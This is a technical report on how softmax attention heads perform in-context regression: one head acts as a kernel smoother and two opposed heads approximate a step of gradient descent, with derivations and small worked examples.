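# One attention head as kernel regression, several heads as gradient descent

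## In-context regression and the predictors compared

In-context regression means predicting the label of a new input from labelled examples in a model's context, without changing the model's parameters. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do this with attention heads. A head scores each example against the new input (the query), turns the scores into weights and returns a weighted average. The standard head computes these weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. A single softmax head predicts by averaging the example labels, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the query.

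Two or more heads trained on linear problems instead settle into groups with opposite signs, and the difference between the groups comes close to the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked this out in detail in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. An earlier hint came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, where a single softmax head fell short of a gradient step and adding a second head closed much of the gap. In this setting, the "averaging by similarity" and "gradient descent" accounts of in-context learning describe the same small formula with different numbers in it.

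### The task

Each training sequence contains L pairs (x_i, y_i) and a query x_q. Each input is a vector of d numbers and each label is a single number. He and colleagues draw the inputs from a standard Gaussian. For each sequence, they draw a new coefficient vector β from a Gaussian with variance 1/d in every coordinate, and set every label to y_i = β·x_i plus noise of variance σ². Memorising one β wouldn't help the model with the next sequence, so its weights can usefully store only a procedure for predicting from the examples.

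The 1/d scaling gives β·x_q a variance of 1 in any dimension, so a model that always answers zero has an expected squared error of 1 + σ². No predictor can remove the σ², which comes from noise in the query's label, so it makes sense to count only the excess error above it, which is 1 for this model.

The sequence enters the model as a matrix with one column per example and a last column for the query:

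```
x_1   x_2   ...   x_L   x_q
y_1   y_2   ...   y_L    0
```

The 0 stands in for the missing label. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same layout but allows vector labels. Stacking x_i on top of y_i is a convenience. In ordinary text the two would arrive as separate tokens, and an earlier layer would have to merge them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens and found signs that its first layer does this. The order of the examples carries no information in this task, so He and colleagues leave out the position signals that a language model needs.

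### From four matrices to two numbers

The column z_i is (x_i, y_i), and the query column z_q is (x_q, 0). A head has a key matrix K, a query matrix Q, a value matrix V and an output matrix O, each of size (d+1) × (d+1). It computes its prediction in four steps.

1. It scores each example with the inner product s_i = (K z_i)·(Q z_q).
2. It applies the softmax, p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). A mask leaves out the query's own column, so the weights p_i cover the L examples and add to one.
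3. It averages the values, Σ p_i V z_i, and multiplies the result by O.
4. The last entry of that vector, in the row where the labels sit, is the prediction.

K and Q enter only through the product KᵀQ, and O and V only through OV. Large parts of these products make no difference either. The query column ends in 0, so the last column of KᵀQ always multiplies zero. And since the prediction is a single entry, only the last row of OV counts. This leaves

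s_i = x_iᵀ A x_q + y_i (b·x_q)

ŷ = Σ p_i (c·x_i + μ y_i)

where A is a d × d block, b and c are vectors of length d, and μ is a number. With d = 5 the two products hold 72 entries, and 36 of them can affect the prediction. A nonzero b would let the labels influence the weights, and a nonzero c would mix the raw inputs into the answer.

He and colleagues trained one-layer models with various numbers of heads from random starting weights, with d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1, for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. In every head b and c came out close to zero, and A came out close to a multiple of the identity matrix, ωI. The pattern appeared early and lasted for the rest of training. Each head then has two numbers left, and its prediction is

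ŷ = μ Σ y_i exp(ω x_i·x_q) / Σ exp(ω x_i·x_q)

The key-query weight ω controls how strongly the head concentrates on inputs similar to the query. If ω is negative, inputs unlike the query get larger weights. The output weight μ rescales the average. A model with several heads sums copies of this formula, each with its own ω and μ.

Training finds this reduced form on these data, but not for all linear regression. When He and colleagues correlated the input coordinates with one another, A was no longer a multiple of the identity. Some other analyses assume part of the form from the start. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) sets b and c to zero and μ to 1, and trains a full matrix in place of ωI. Chen and colleagues start training from weights already aligned with the directions of the data, a choice partly justified by their proof that the best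 single-head weights align in the same way.

### The yardsticks

To determine what a trained head computes, we need to compare it with known predictors. The simplest is nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the example closest to the query.

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, is a softer version of the same idea. It predicts an average of the labels,

ŷ = Σ k(x_q, x_i) y_i / Σ k(x_q, x_i)

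with weights from a similarity function k, the kernel. A common choice is k = exp(−r²/h), where r is the distance between the two inputs and h sets the bandwidth, meaning the distance over which examples get appreciable weight. As the bandwidth shrinks, the estimator turns into nearest neighbour. As it grows, the estimator turns into a plain average of all the labels. Collins and colleagues describe the trade-off between these extremes: a wide window averages away more of the noise but pulls in labels from places where the function has a different value. The reduced softmax head belongs to this family, apart from the factor μ, with exp(ω x_i·x_q) as its kernel.

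Nothing so far assumes that the labels are linear in the inputs. Gradient descent on a linear model does assume it. Take a model that predicts w·x, with the squared loss

J(w) = (1/2L) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

The gradient is (1/L) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 it equals −(1/L) Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η leads to w = (η/L) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for the query is then

ŷ = (η/L) Σ y_i x_i·x_q

This prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels. The weight on y_i is (η/L) x_i·x_q, which can be negative, and the weights need not add to one. Negative weights are useful on linear problems because they flip the sign of a label, which a kernel with positive weights cannot do. If the function is linear and passes through zero, a label of 3 at some input implies a label of −3 at the opposite input, so an example on the far side of the origin is as informative as one nearby.

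The debiased version subtracts the average input x̄ from each x_i first:

ŷ = (η/L) Σ y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_q

Its weights add to zero, so raising every label by the same constant does not change the prediction. This version matters here because an opposed pair of softmax heads approximates it rather than the plain version. With many examples per dimension, x̄ is close to zero, so the two versions give nearly the same prediction.

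Ridge regression is the best any predictor can do on Gaussian linear data. For squared error the ideal answer is the average of β·x_q over all coefficient vectors, each in proportion to its probability once the examples are known. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, that average coincides with the prediction of the single most probable β, which minimises

Σ (y_i − β·x_i)² + dσ² |β|²

The penalty dσ² comes from the prior variance of 1/d, and in the experiments of He and colleagues it is 0.5. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, use a prior variance of 1, which makes the penalty σ². Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, and the two linear predictors look like this:

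- ridge: x_qᵀ (XᵀX + dσ² I)⁻¹ Xᵀ y
- one gradient step: x_qᵀ (η/L) Xᵀ y

The gradient step uses a single number where ridge regression uses the inverse of a matrix. If the inputs have independent coordinates with variance 1, XᵀX is close to L times the identity when L is much larger than d. The inverse is then close to 1/L times the identity, so a single step with η near 1 gives nearly the ideal answer. With few examples per dimension, XᵀX is far from a multiple of the identity, and a single number approximates the inverse poorly.

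### Attention without the softmax

Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw inner products as weights. With this change and a factor of 1/L in front, the reduced head's prediction becomes (1/L) Σ μ y_i ω x_i·x_q, which is exactly the gradient step with η = μω.

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights of this kind and showed that training a linear head produces them, up to a rescaling that leaves the predictions unchanged. Proofs followed in the same year. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best single linear head takes one preconditioned gradient step, in which a fixed matrix first multiplies the gradient. Mahankali and colleagues proved that for standard Gaussian inputs the best head takes a plain step, even for a broad class of nonlinear labels. *Trained Transformers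 Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) showed that training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches such a solution from suitable starting weights.

The fixed matrix corrects the error a plain step makes when the input covariance Λ is not the identity. Zhang and colleagues point out that, as the number of examples grows, the prediction from a plain step with η = 1 approaches x_qᵀΛβ instead of the correct x_qᵀβ. Multiplying by roughly the inverse of Λ fixes this. For noise-free labels and inputs with identity covariance, the matrix reduces to a step size of 1/(1 + (d+1)/L), which is about 0.87 for d = 5 and L = 40 and smaller with fewer examples.

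Linear attention can't imitate nearest neighbour, though. Collins and colleagues note that scaling up its key-query matrix scales all the weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights on a near example and a far one never changes. In a softmax head, a larger ω does change that ratio, which lets the head narrow its window.

The difference between softmax and linear attention shrinks in very long prompts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares training a softmax layer on finite prompts with training a linear layer on infinitely long ones, using in-context linear regression as a worked example. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) describes a single softmax head as one gradient step on the expected loss. Its proof shows that, as the context grows, the head's output converges to the gradient-step prediction times a factor that can depend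 on the query. One softmax head can therefore act like gradient descent on long prompts, and the contrast between one head and several applies to prompts of limited length, such as the 40-example prompts that He and colleagues train on.

### Four points to compute with

A data set small enough to work through by hand shows how the predictors differ. Its one-dimensional inputs are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and its noise-free labels, y = 2x, are −2, 0, 2 and 4. The query is 1, so the true answer is 2. The table lists the weight that each predictor puts on each label, with η = 1 for both gradient steps.

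| Predictor | y = −2 | y = 0 | y = 2 | y = 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One gradient step | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Debiased gradient step | −3/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2.5 |
| Ridge with zero penalty | −1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 |

Nearest neighbour gets the right answer because an example happens to be exactly at the query. At a query of 3, where the true value is 6, it returns 4, the label of the last point. The gradient step returns 9 there and the debiased step returns 7.5. Both steps give predictions that are proportional to the true value but too large, by 50% for the plain step and 25% for the debiased step at every nonzero query.

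With η = 1, the debiased step multiplies the query by the covariance of inputs and labels, which is 2.5 here. The slope of a fitted line is that covariance divided by the variance of the inputs, so the step is missing the division. The inputs have mean 0.5 and variance (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25, and 2.5/1.25 = 2 is the slope of y = 2x. The plain step multiplies the query by 3, and dividing that by the mean square of the inputs, 1.5, also gives 2.

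Dividing by the variance is preconditioning in one dimension. The variance here, 1.25, is computed from these four points, whereas a trained linear head applies a fixed correction that suits the typical prompt in its training data. If the training inputs had variance 1 and the prompts were long, the learned step size would be close to 1, and the head would overshoot on these four points because they are more spread out.

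## What one softmax head computes

Write k_i for exp(ω x_i·x_q), the kernel value of example i. The reduced head from the previous section then predicts

ŷ = μ Σ k_i y_i / Σ k_i

Every k_i is positive, so this is a Nadaraya-Watson estimator times μ. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any data and any ω, trained or not.

The same fraction solves a small fitting problem. Take one query, and look for the single number c that comes closest to the labels when errors on examples with large k_i count for more:

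J(c) = ½ Σ k_i (y_i − c)²

The derivative is −Σ k_i (y_i − c), which is zero at c = Σ k_i y_i / Σ k_i. A head with μ = 1 therefore fits a new constant for each query by weighted least squares. Statisticians call this a local constant fit, but it is only local if k_i falls as x_i gets further from the query, which depends on the lengths of the inputs.

### Inputs of equal length

Suppose every input lies on the unit sphere, so that |x_i| = |x_q| = 1. Expanding the squared distance gives |x_i − x_q|² = 2 − 2 x_i·x_q, or x_i·x_q = 1 − |x_i − x_q|²/2. The kernel value is then

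exp(ω x_i·x_q) = exp(ω) · exp(−ω |x_i − x_q|²/2)

The factor exp(ω) is the same for every example, so it cancels between numerator and denominator. For positive ω, this leaves a Gaussian kernel with squared bandwidth 1/ω (in the form exp(−r²/h), h is 2/ω). An example at distance 1/√ω from the query gets about 61% of the weight of an example at the query. Quadrupling ω halves the kernel's width.

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) applies this identity to the attention heads of ordinary transformers. Those heads divide the inner product of key and query by √D, where D is the number of entries in each vector. Some large models also rescale keys and queries to a fixed length (query-key normalisation), which helps keep training stable. If that length is 1, ω equals 1/√D and the head is exactly a Gaussian-kernel average.

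The window is very wide, though. For D = 64, ω is 1/8 and the bandwidth is about 2.8, which is more than the diameter of the sphere. A key pointing in the same direction as the query gets only 1.28 times the weight of one pointing in the opposite direction. A head with unit-length vectors and no other multiplier would compute nearly a plain average, so it needs a learned scale to pick out particular examples.

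### Inputs of different lengths

Off the sphere the squared lengths no longer cancel. The kernel value splits into three factors:

exp(ω x_i·x_q) = exp(ω |x_q|²/2) · exp(ω |x_i|²/2) · exp(−ω |x_i − x_q|²/2)

The factor with |x_q|² is the same for every example, so it cancels. The factor with |x_i|² remains and, for positive ω, gives more weight to inputs with larger norms.

For standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, |x|² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). If ω = 1/√d, the scale that He and colleagues quote for a trained single head, an input one standard deviation above the mean in squared length gets about four times the factor of an input one standard deviation below it. The exact ratio is e^√2 in every dimension.

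The inner product x_i·x_q is |x_q| times the component of x_i along the query. All examples on a plane perpendicular to the query therefore get equal weight, however far apart they are, whereas a Gaussian kernel gives equal weight to examples on a sphere around the query. Scaling x_q by any factor has the same effect on the weights as scaling ω by that factor, and a query at the origin always gets the plain mean.

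The length factor can also correct a bias in the Gaussian kernel. Gaussian inputs are denser towards the origin, so a Gaussian kernel around x_q picks up more examples on the side nearer the origin. With very many examples, the weighted average of the inputs approaches ω x_q/(1 + ω), which falls short of the query. The length factor moves that average outwards to ω x_q. If the labels are linear and μ = 1, the head's prediction approaches ω β·x_q. At ω = 1 this is exactly right, while the Gaussian kernel gives half the right answer. These results hold in the limit of many examples, whereas with 40 examples in five dimensions and ω = 1, a few examples would typically carry most of the weight.

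Researchers disagree about whether a head with unequal lengths still counts as local regression. Wang and colleagues call normalisation mathematically necessary for softmax attention to be a proper local constant regressor. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, reply that it is not strictly necessary. They argue that the leftover length term can act like a positional encoding, which also adds a bias to each score, and that the overall scale adapts the bandwidth to the data. The least-squares derivation above works with any positive weights, so Zuo and colleagues are right that the head still performs a regression, though not always one on the nearest examples.

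In full-size models the difference may be small. Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, trained translation models with several kernels in place of the usual exponentiated inner product, keeping the separate key and query matrices. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. On a small German-English data set, the standard kernel scored 30.41 and the Gaussian kernel 30.32. On a larger English-French set, the standard kernel scored 35.11 and the Gaussian 35.57. Dropping the length factor may have had little effect because a deep model, unlike a one-layer model that works directly on the raw inputs, has other layers that can adjust the lengths of its vectors.

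### From the plain mean to a single example

The four points from the previous section illustrate the effect of ω. Their inputs are −1, 0, 1 and 2, their labels are y = 2x, and the query is 1, so the true answer is 2. For each value of ω, the table gives the weights and prediction of a head with μ = 1, and the prediction of a Gaussian kernel exp(−ω|x_i − x_q|²/2).

| ω | y = −2 | y = 0 | y = 2 | y = 4 | Head | Gaussian kernel |
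|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.99 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At ω = 0 every example has the same weight, so the prediction is the mean label. As ω grows, the Gaussian kernel concentrates its weight on the example at x = 1, which is exactly at the query. The softmax head instead concentrates its weight on the example at x = 2, because that example has a larger inner product with the query (2·1 rather than 1·1). At ω = 10 the head predicts 4, the label of this outermost point.

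As the head's prediction at a query of 1 moves from 1 to 4, it passes through the correct value at ω ≈ 0.42. This match is a coincidence, because with the same ω the head predicts 0 at a query of −1, where the correct value is −2, and 2.77 at a query of 2, where the correct value is 4.

A larger ω also makes the prediction noisier. If every label carries independent noise of variance σ², that noise adds a variance of μ²σ² Σ p_i² to the prediction, where the p_i are the softmax weights. For μ = 1, this added variance is 0.25σ² at ω = 0, 0.48σ² at ω = 1 and σ² at ω = 10, where the prediction depends on a single label.

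As ω grows, all the weight moves to the example with the largest inner product with the query, because the ratio of the weights on two examples is exp(ω(x_i − x_j)·x_q), which grows without bound if x_i has the larger inner product. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that on a unit sphere this is also the nearest example.

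We can also bound how quickly the head approaches nearest-neighbor prediction as ω grows. If every other example is further from the query than the nearest one by at least δ in squared distance, the total weight on those other examples is at most (L − 1) exp(−ωδ/2). With 40 examples and δ = 0.1, an ω of about 165 is enough to keep that weight below 1%. Near-ties need a much larger ω, and when examples are exactly tied for nearest, the head averages their labels.

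Li and colleagues leave the query's own column inside the softmax. The label in that column is the placeholder 0, and on the sphere no vector has a larger inner product with the query than the query itself. Without a mask or another correction, the prediction would therefore go to 0 as ω grows. They add an indicator entry that marks the query's column, and a separate weight on this entry lowers that column's score.

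Off the sphere, the limit differs from nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbour uses every example at some query, since each one is the nearest to its own position. In the limit, the head uses the example with the largest inner product, and for any nonzero query this is a corner of the cloud of inputs, never an example in the interior. On the four points only x = −1 and x = 2 are corners, so the head returns −2 for every negative query, 4 for every positive one and the mean, 1, at zero. On a sphere every point is a corner, so the difference disappears.

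### The range of the labels and the output weight

The softmax weights are positive and add to one, so with μ = 1 the prediction lies between the smallest and largest labels in the prompt. On the four points it can't exceed 4, even at a query of 3, where the true value is 6. At ω = 1 the head predicts 3.90 for that query.

Other values of μ scale this interval. If μ is positive, the interval runs from μ times the smallest label to μ times the largest. A μ of 1.54 would raise the prediction at the query of 3 to 6, but it would also raise the prediction at the query of 1 from 2.99 to about 4.6, further from the true value of 2. Because μ is the same for every query, it can't correct an error that varies between queries.

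With μ ≠ 1 the head also stops reproducing constants. If every label is 5, a head with μ = 1 returns 5, and a head with μ = 0.8 returns 4. When the coefficients have mean zero, as in the linear tasks of He and colleagues, shrinking towards zero can still help. It multiplies the noise variance by μ² but loses some accuracy in the signal. A negative μ reverses the sign of the average. With a positive ω this is of little use on these tasks, because the head then predicts the opposite of what similar examples suggest.

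### Similarities that are not kernels

So far "kernel" has meant any function that supplies weights, and the Nadaraya-Watson formula requires only that the weights be positive. Much of kernel theory uses a stricter definition. A Mercer kernel must be symmetric, k(x, x') = k(x', x), and positive semidefinite, meaning that Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is at least zero for any points x_i and numbers c_i. These two properties guarantee that k(x, x') is an inner product between transformed versions of x and x'.

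The function exp(ω x·x') passes both tests when ω is positive. When ω is negative, it is still symmetric but fails the other test, because the double sum can be negative. For example, with ω = −1, the points 1 and −1, and c = (1, −1), the double sum is 2e⁻¹ − 2e, about −4.7.

With general key and query matrices, the kernel is also no longer guaranteed to be symmetric. The score is x_iᵀ A x_q, where A comes from the product KᵀQ and need not be symmetric. For example, if A is the 2×2 matrix with a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, an example (1, 0) and a query (0, 1) give a score of 1 and a kernel value of e. Swapping the two vectors gives a score of 0 and a kernel value of 1. This asymmetry is useful in text, because interpreting a pronoun may require information from an earlier name, while interpreting the name doesn't require the pronoun.

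Wright and Gonzalez treat the exponentiated score as a kernel between two different sets, with one transformation for queries and another for keys. The corresponding functions belong to a pair of Banach spaces, which, unlike the Hilbert space of a Mercer kernel, need not have an inner product. They also prove that if small neural networks produce the keys and queries, their inner product can approximate any continuous function of the pair. A head preceded by such networks could therefore learn a "similarity" that doesn't resemble closeness.

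Dividing by the sum also conflicts with the strict definition of a kernel. The softmax weight on x_i depends on every other example in the prompt, so it isn't a function of a pair of inputs. Collins and colleagues therefore say that the softmax activation is not a kernel. They still read the head as a Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which is consistent because the exponential inside the softmax can be a kernel.

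### From curve smoothing to test-time regression

Nadaraya and Watson published their estimator in separate papers in 1964 to estimate a function from scattered observations without assuming a formula for it. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai et al., 2019) later linked it to transformers by describing attention as a kernel smoother over the inputs. In this view, the kernel is a part of the architecture that a designer can replace.

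More recent work starts with the regression and derives the layer from it. In the framework of Wang and colleagues, a layer fits a function during the forward pass, with keys as inputs and values as labels, and evaluates it at the query. The designer chooses how much weight each pair gets, what class of functions to fit and how to solve the fitting problem. Linear attention fits one linear map to all pairs with equal weight, but crudely approximates the solution by replacing the matrix XᵀX with the identity. Softmax attention with unit-length vectors solves its fitting problem exactly, but the functions it fits are limited to a constant near each query.

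An obvious next step is to fit a line near each query instead of a constant. The local linear prediction is

ŷ = (weighted mean label) − (local slope) · (weighted mean input − x_q)

With ω = 1 on the four points, the weighted mean label is 2.985 and the weighted mean input is 1.493, which is 0.493 above the query of 1. The local slope is 2, so the corrected prediction is 2.985 − 0.985 = 2, the true answer. At the query of 3, the same correction raises the prediction from 3.90 to 6. The correction doesn't change the weights, and it works here for any ω because the labels lie exactly on a line.

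The failure at x = 3 is boundary bias, which affects local constant fits wherever the examples lie mostly on one side of the query. Zuo and colleagues quantify it for functions that are steep at the edge of the input region, using the best bandwidth for each method. The squared error of the local constant fit falls no faster than L^(−3/(d+3)), and that of the local linear fit falls at least as fast as L^(−4/(d+4)). In five dimensions the exponents are −3/8 and −4/9. At those rates, ten times as many examples would leave 42% of the error with the local constant fit and 36% with the local linear fit, so the gain from fitting lines is modest. If the function is curved, the error of a single global linear fit does not vanish however many examples there are. On the linear tasks in this report's main experiments, the global linear fit does best because the target functions are linear.

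Wang and colleagues tested these estimators with no learned parameters. They generated 256 vectors of 64 entries from a process that changes quickly for the first quarter of the sequence and slowly afterwards, and had each layer predict the next vector. Least squares with equal weights kept a high error after the switch because it weighted old data as heavily as new data. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the earlier vectors were unlike the later ones and so got little weight. The local linear version adapted even better, and linear attention did worst. This is good evidence that weighting by similarity improves predictions even without training, though the task was one where old data are misleading.

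### Gradient descent in a space of functions

The exponential weights can also be interpreted as gradient descent. In *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) take the gradient steps in a space of functions, whereas earlier work took them on a vector of coefficients.

A Mercer kernel k generates a space of functions with an inner product, built so that the value f(x_i) equals the inner product of f with the function k(·, x_i). Take the squared loss

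J(f) = ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²

Since f(x_i) is an inner product with k(·, x_i), its gradient with respect to f is k(·, x_i). The gradient of the loss is then Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) k(·, x_i), and a step of size r leads from f to

f + r Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) k(·, x_i)

One gradient descent step from the zero function gives the prediction r Σ y_i k(x_i, x_q) at the query. This is an attention layer with k as its weights and no normalisation. If k is the plain inner product, the prediction is the familiar one-step predictor with r = η/L. If k is exp(ω x·x'), the prediction is the numerator of the softmax head. Cheng and colleagues point out that the softmax version differs only by the factor 1/Σ k(x_j, x_q). This factor in effect makes the step size depend on the query.

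That factor keeps the prediction bounded. On the four points with ω = 1 and r = 1/4, the unnormalised step and a head with μ = 1 both predict 1 at a query of 0. At a query of 3, the unnormalised step predicts about 413 and the head predicts 3.90. But if many examples are spread evenly over a sphere, the sum Σ k(x_j, x_q) is almost the same for every query. The normalisation is then nearly constant, so the softmax head takes nearly the same functional gradient step as the unnormalised layer with a suitable r.

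One step also leaves out a correction for the overlap between examples. Full kernel regression predicts yᵀ G⁻¹ k_q, where G holds the kernel values between all pairs of examples and k_q holds those between each example and the query. A single step replaces G⁻¹ with the number r, as the linear gradient step did with the inverse in ridge regression. More layers can take further steps and build up the inverse. Cheng and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the best possible one as layers are added, if the labels come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian) with the same kernel as the attention. Collins and colleagues object that this guarantee requires the two kernels to match exactly and so doesn't cover softmax.

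Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that normalisation has advantages. They trained models on unit-sphere inputs with labels from an exponential-kernel process, the case where unnormalised exponential attention should in theory do better. With three layers and six or more examples, softmax was more accurate than the exponential version. With 14 examples, the gap was very small from six layers on, and with six examples, the exponential version was the most accurate from five layers on. They conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses scarce data less effectively.

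The normalised head also computes a gradient step, on the weighted loss J(c) for a single constant c. At c = 0, the gradient of J is −Σ k_i y_i and its second derivative is Σ k_i. A step of size μ/Σ k_i from zero therefore gives μ Σ k_i y_i / Σ k_i, which is the head's prediction. The step reaches the minimum if μ = 1, stops short of it if 0 < μ < 1, and overshoots it if μ > 1.

Kernel regression can also be described as gradient descent. A softmax head takes one gradient step on a constant that it fits separately for each query, while the linear predictor takes one gradient step on coefficients shared by all queries. In practice, they differ in that only the linear step can mix positive and negative weights on the labels.

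## What two or more heads can compute together

A single softmax head gives all the labels weights of the same sign. Subtracting one head from another allows weights of both signs, and two heads with small, opposite key-query weights can approximate the debiased gradient step as closely as we like. This follows from how one head's prediction changes as ω moves away from zero.

### One head near ω = 0

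Write s_i for the score x_i·x_q, a bar for an average over the L examples, and m(ω) for the prediction of a head with μ = 1. At ω = 0 the head returns the mean label ȳ. Raising ω moves weight towards examples with above-average scores, and differentiating the softmax shows that m changes at a rate equal to the weighted covariance of labels and scores. At ω = 0 every weight is 1/L, so the rate there is

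m′(0) = (1/L) Σ y_i (s_i − s̄) = (1/L) Σ y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_q

This is the debiased gradient step with η = 1. In other words, the gradient-descent prediction is the slope of a softmax head's output with respect to its own key-query weight. Higher derivatives give the rest of the series:

m(ω) = ȳ + ωC + (ω²/2) D + (ω³/6) E + …

```
C = (1/L) Σ (y_i − ȳ)(s_i − s̄)
D = (1/L) Σ (y_i − ȳ)(s_i − s̄)²
E = (1/L) Σ (y_i − ȳ)(s_i − s̄)³ − 3·C·(variance of the scores)
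```

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) makes the same expansion for the softmax weights themselves. To first order, the weight on example i is 1/L + ω(s_i − s̄)/L. The −s̄ term comes from the softmax denominator and causes the debiasing. On the four points from the earlier sections (inputs −1, 0, 1, 2, labels y = 2x, query 1), this formula with ω = 0.1 gives weights of 0.2125, 0.2375, 0.2625 and 0.2875. The exact weights are 0.2138, 0.2363, 0.2612 and 0.2887.

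One head can't isolate the term ωC. Its output weight would have to be η/ω to bring that term up to the right size, and the same factor multiplies the mean label:

(η/ω) m(ω) = ηȳ/ω + ηC + …

On the four points, a head with ω = 0.1 and μ = 10 predicts 12.49. The mean label accounts for 10 of this, and the debiased step is only 2.5. A smaller ω makes the problem worse.

If the mean label were exactly zero, one head would be enough. In the prompts of He and colleagues, the mean label is zero on average, but with 40 examples it has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Multiplying by 10 raises this to 1.7, which is more than the standard deviation of the answer.

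Longer prompts shrink ȳ, so one head does better on them. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that with infinitely many Gaussian examples, a softmax head and a linear head with the same parameters make the same prediction, provided the values have no constant offset. With finite prompts, in the experiments of *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, a linear layer consistently outperformed a softmax layer, though the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

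### Subtracting the opposite head

Now take two heads, one with ω = γ and one with ω = −γ. Their series agree in every even-order term and have opposite signs in every odd-order term. The mean label and D therefore cancel in the difference:

m(γ) − m(−γ) = 2γC + (γ³/3) E + …

Giving the heads output weights of +η/(2γ) and −η/(2γ) yields

ŷ = ηC + (ηγ²/6) E + …

The first term is the debiased gradient step with step size η. He et al. derive it by expanding the exponentials to first order and subtracting. The formula is a central difference, a numerical estimate of a derivative, taken here in ω around zero.

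With η = 1, the debiased step on the four points predicts 2.5 at a query of 1. The table compares this with the predictions from several choices of heads.

| Key-query weights | Head outputs before μ | Output weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 alone | 1.2493 | 10 | 12.49 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1.2493 and 0.7507 | 5 and −5 | 2.493 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 1.4944 and 0.5056 | 2.5 and −2.5 | 2.472 |
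| 1 and −1 | 2.985 and −0.985 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.985 |

Doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the error about fourfold, from 0.007 to 0.028, as expected from the γ² term. At γ = 0.1, the combined weights on the four labels are −0.374, −0.124, 0.124 and 0.374, compared with −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375 for the debiased step.

The pair at ±1 comes close to the true answer of 2, but only by coincidence. At a query of 2, it predicts 2.69, while the true answer is 4 and the debiased step gives 5.

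Some properties of the pair hold exactly for any γ. Adding a constant to every label doesn't change the prediction, because each head's softmax weights sum to one and the two output weights sum to zero. Reversing the sign of the query swaps the two heads' softmax weights, which reverses the sign of the prediction. The prediction is therefore zero when the query is at the origin.

The pair approximates gradient descent less well as the query gets longer. Lengthening the query has the same effect as raising γ, so the relative error grows with γ²|x_q|². With γ = 0.1, the pair predicts 7.32 at a query of 3, where the gradient step predicts 7.5, and 19.9 at a query of 10, where the gradient step predicts 25. The gradient step's prediction has no upper limit, but the pair's can never exceed 30, which is the output weight of 5 times the label range of 6.

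### How small the error is

For a fixed prompt, the error shrinks as γ². The published guarantee is weaker. Theorem 4.2(i) of He and colleagues covers any model whose heads all have |ω| = γ, with output weights summing to η/(2γ) over the positive heads and −η/(2γ) over the negative heads. With probability at least 1 − δ over the prompt, the gap to the debiased step is at most of order

√(1 + σ²) · γ · d

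up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires L to be at least of order log(1/δ), and γ to be at most of order 1/(√d · log(L/δ)).

This bound falls only linearly in γ because the proof is loose. The proof splits the gap into a difference of unnormalised exponentials and one normalisation correction for each head, then bounds the absolute value of each piece. The two corrections contain γ² terms of equal size and opposite sign, but the proof bounds them separately, so these terms don't cancel. Multiplying them by an output weight of order 1/γ leaves a term of order γ.

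The difference matters at the sizes that training produces. In the two-head model of He and colleagues, γ was about 0.13 with d = 5 and σ² = 0.1, so the bound's main factor is 0.68 before constants or logarithms. That is too large to be useful for predictions whose typical size is 1. The E term gives a much smaller estimate. For Gaussian inputs and linear labels, E tends to zero as L grows, and at L = 40 its random fluctuation contributes a typical gap of about 0.02.

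In exact arithmetic, γ could be as small as we like. On a real computer, a small γ amplifies rounding errors, because the pair subtracts two nearly equal numbers and multiplies the result by a large one. With γ = 0.001 the output weights are ±500, so a rounding error of 0.0005 in each head could move the prediction by 0.5.

### Other functions in place of the exponential

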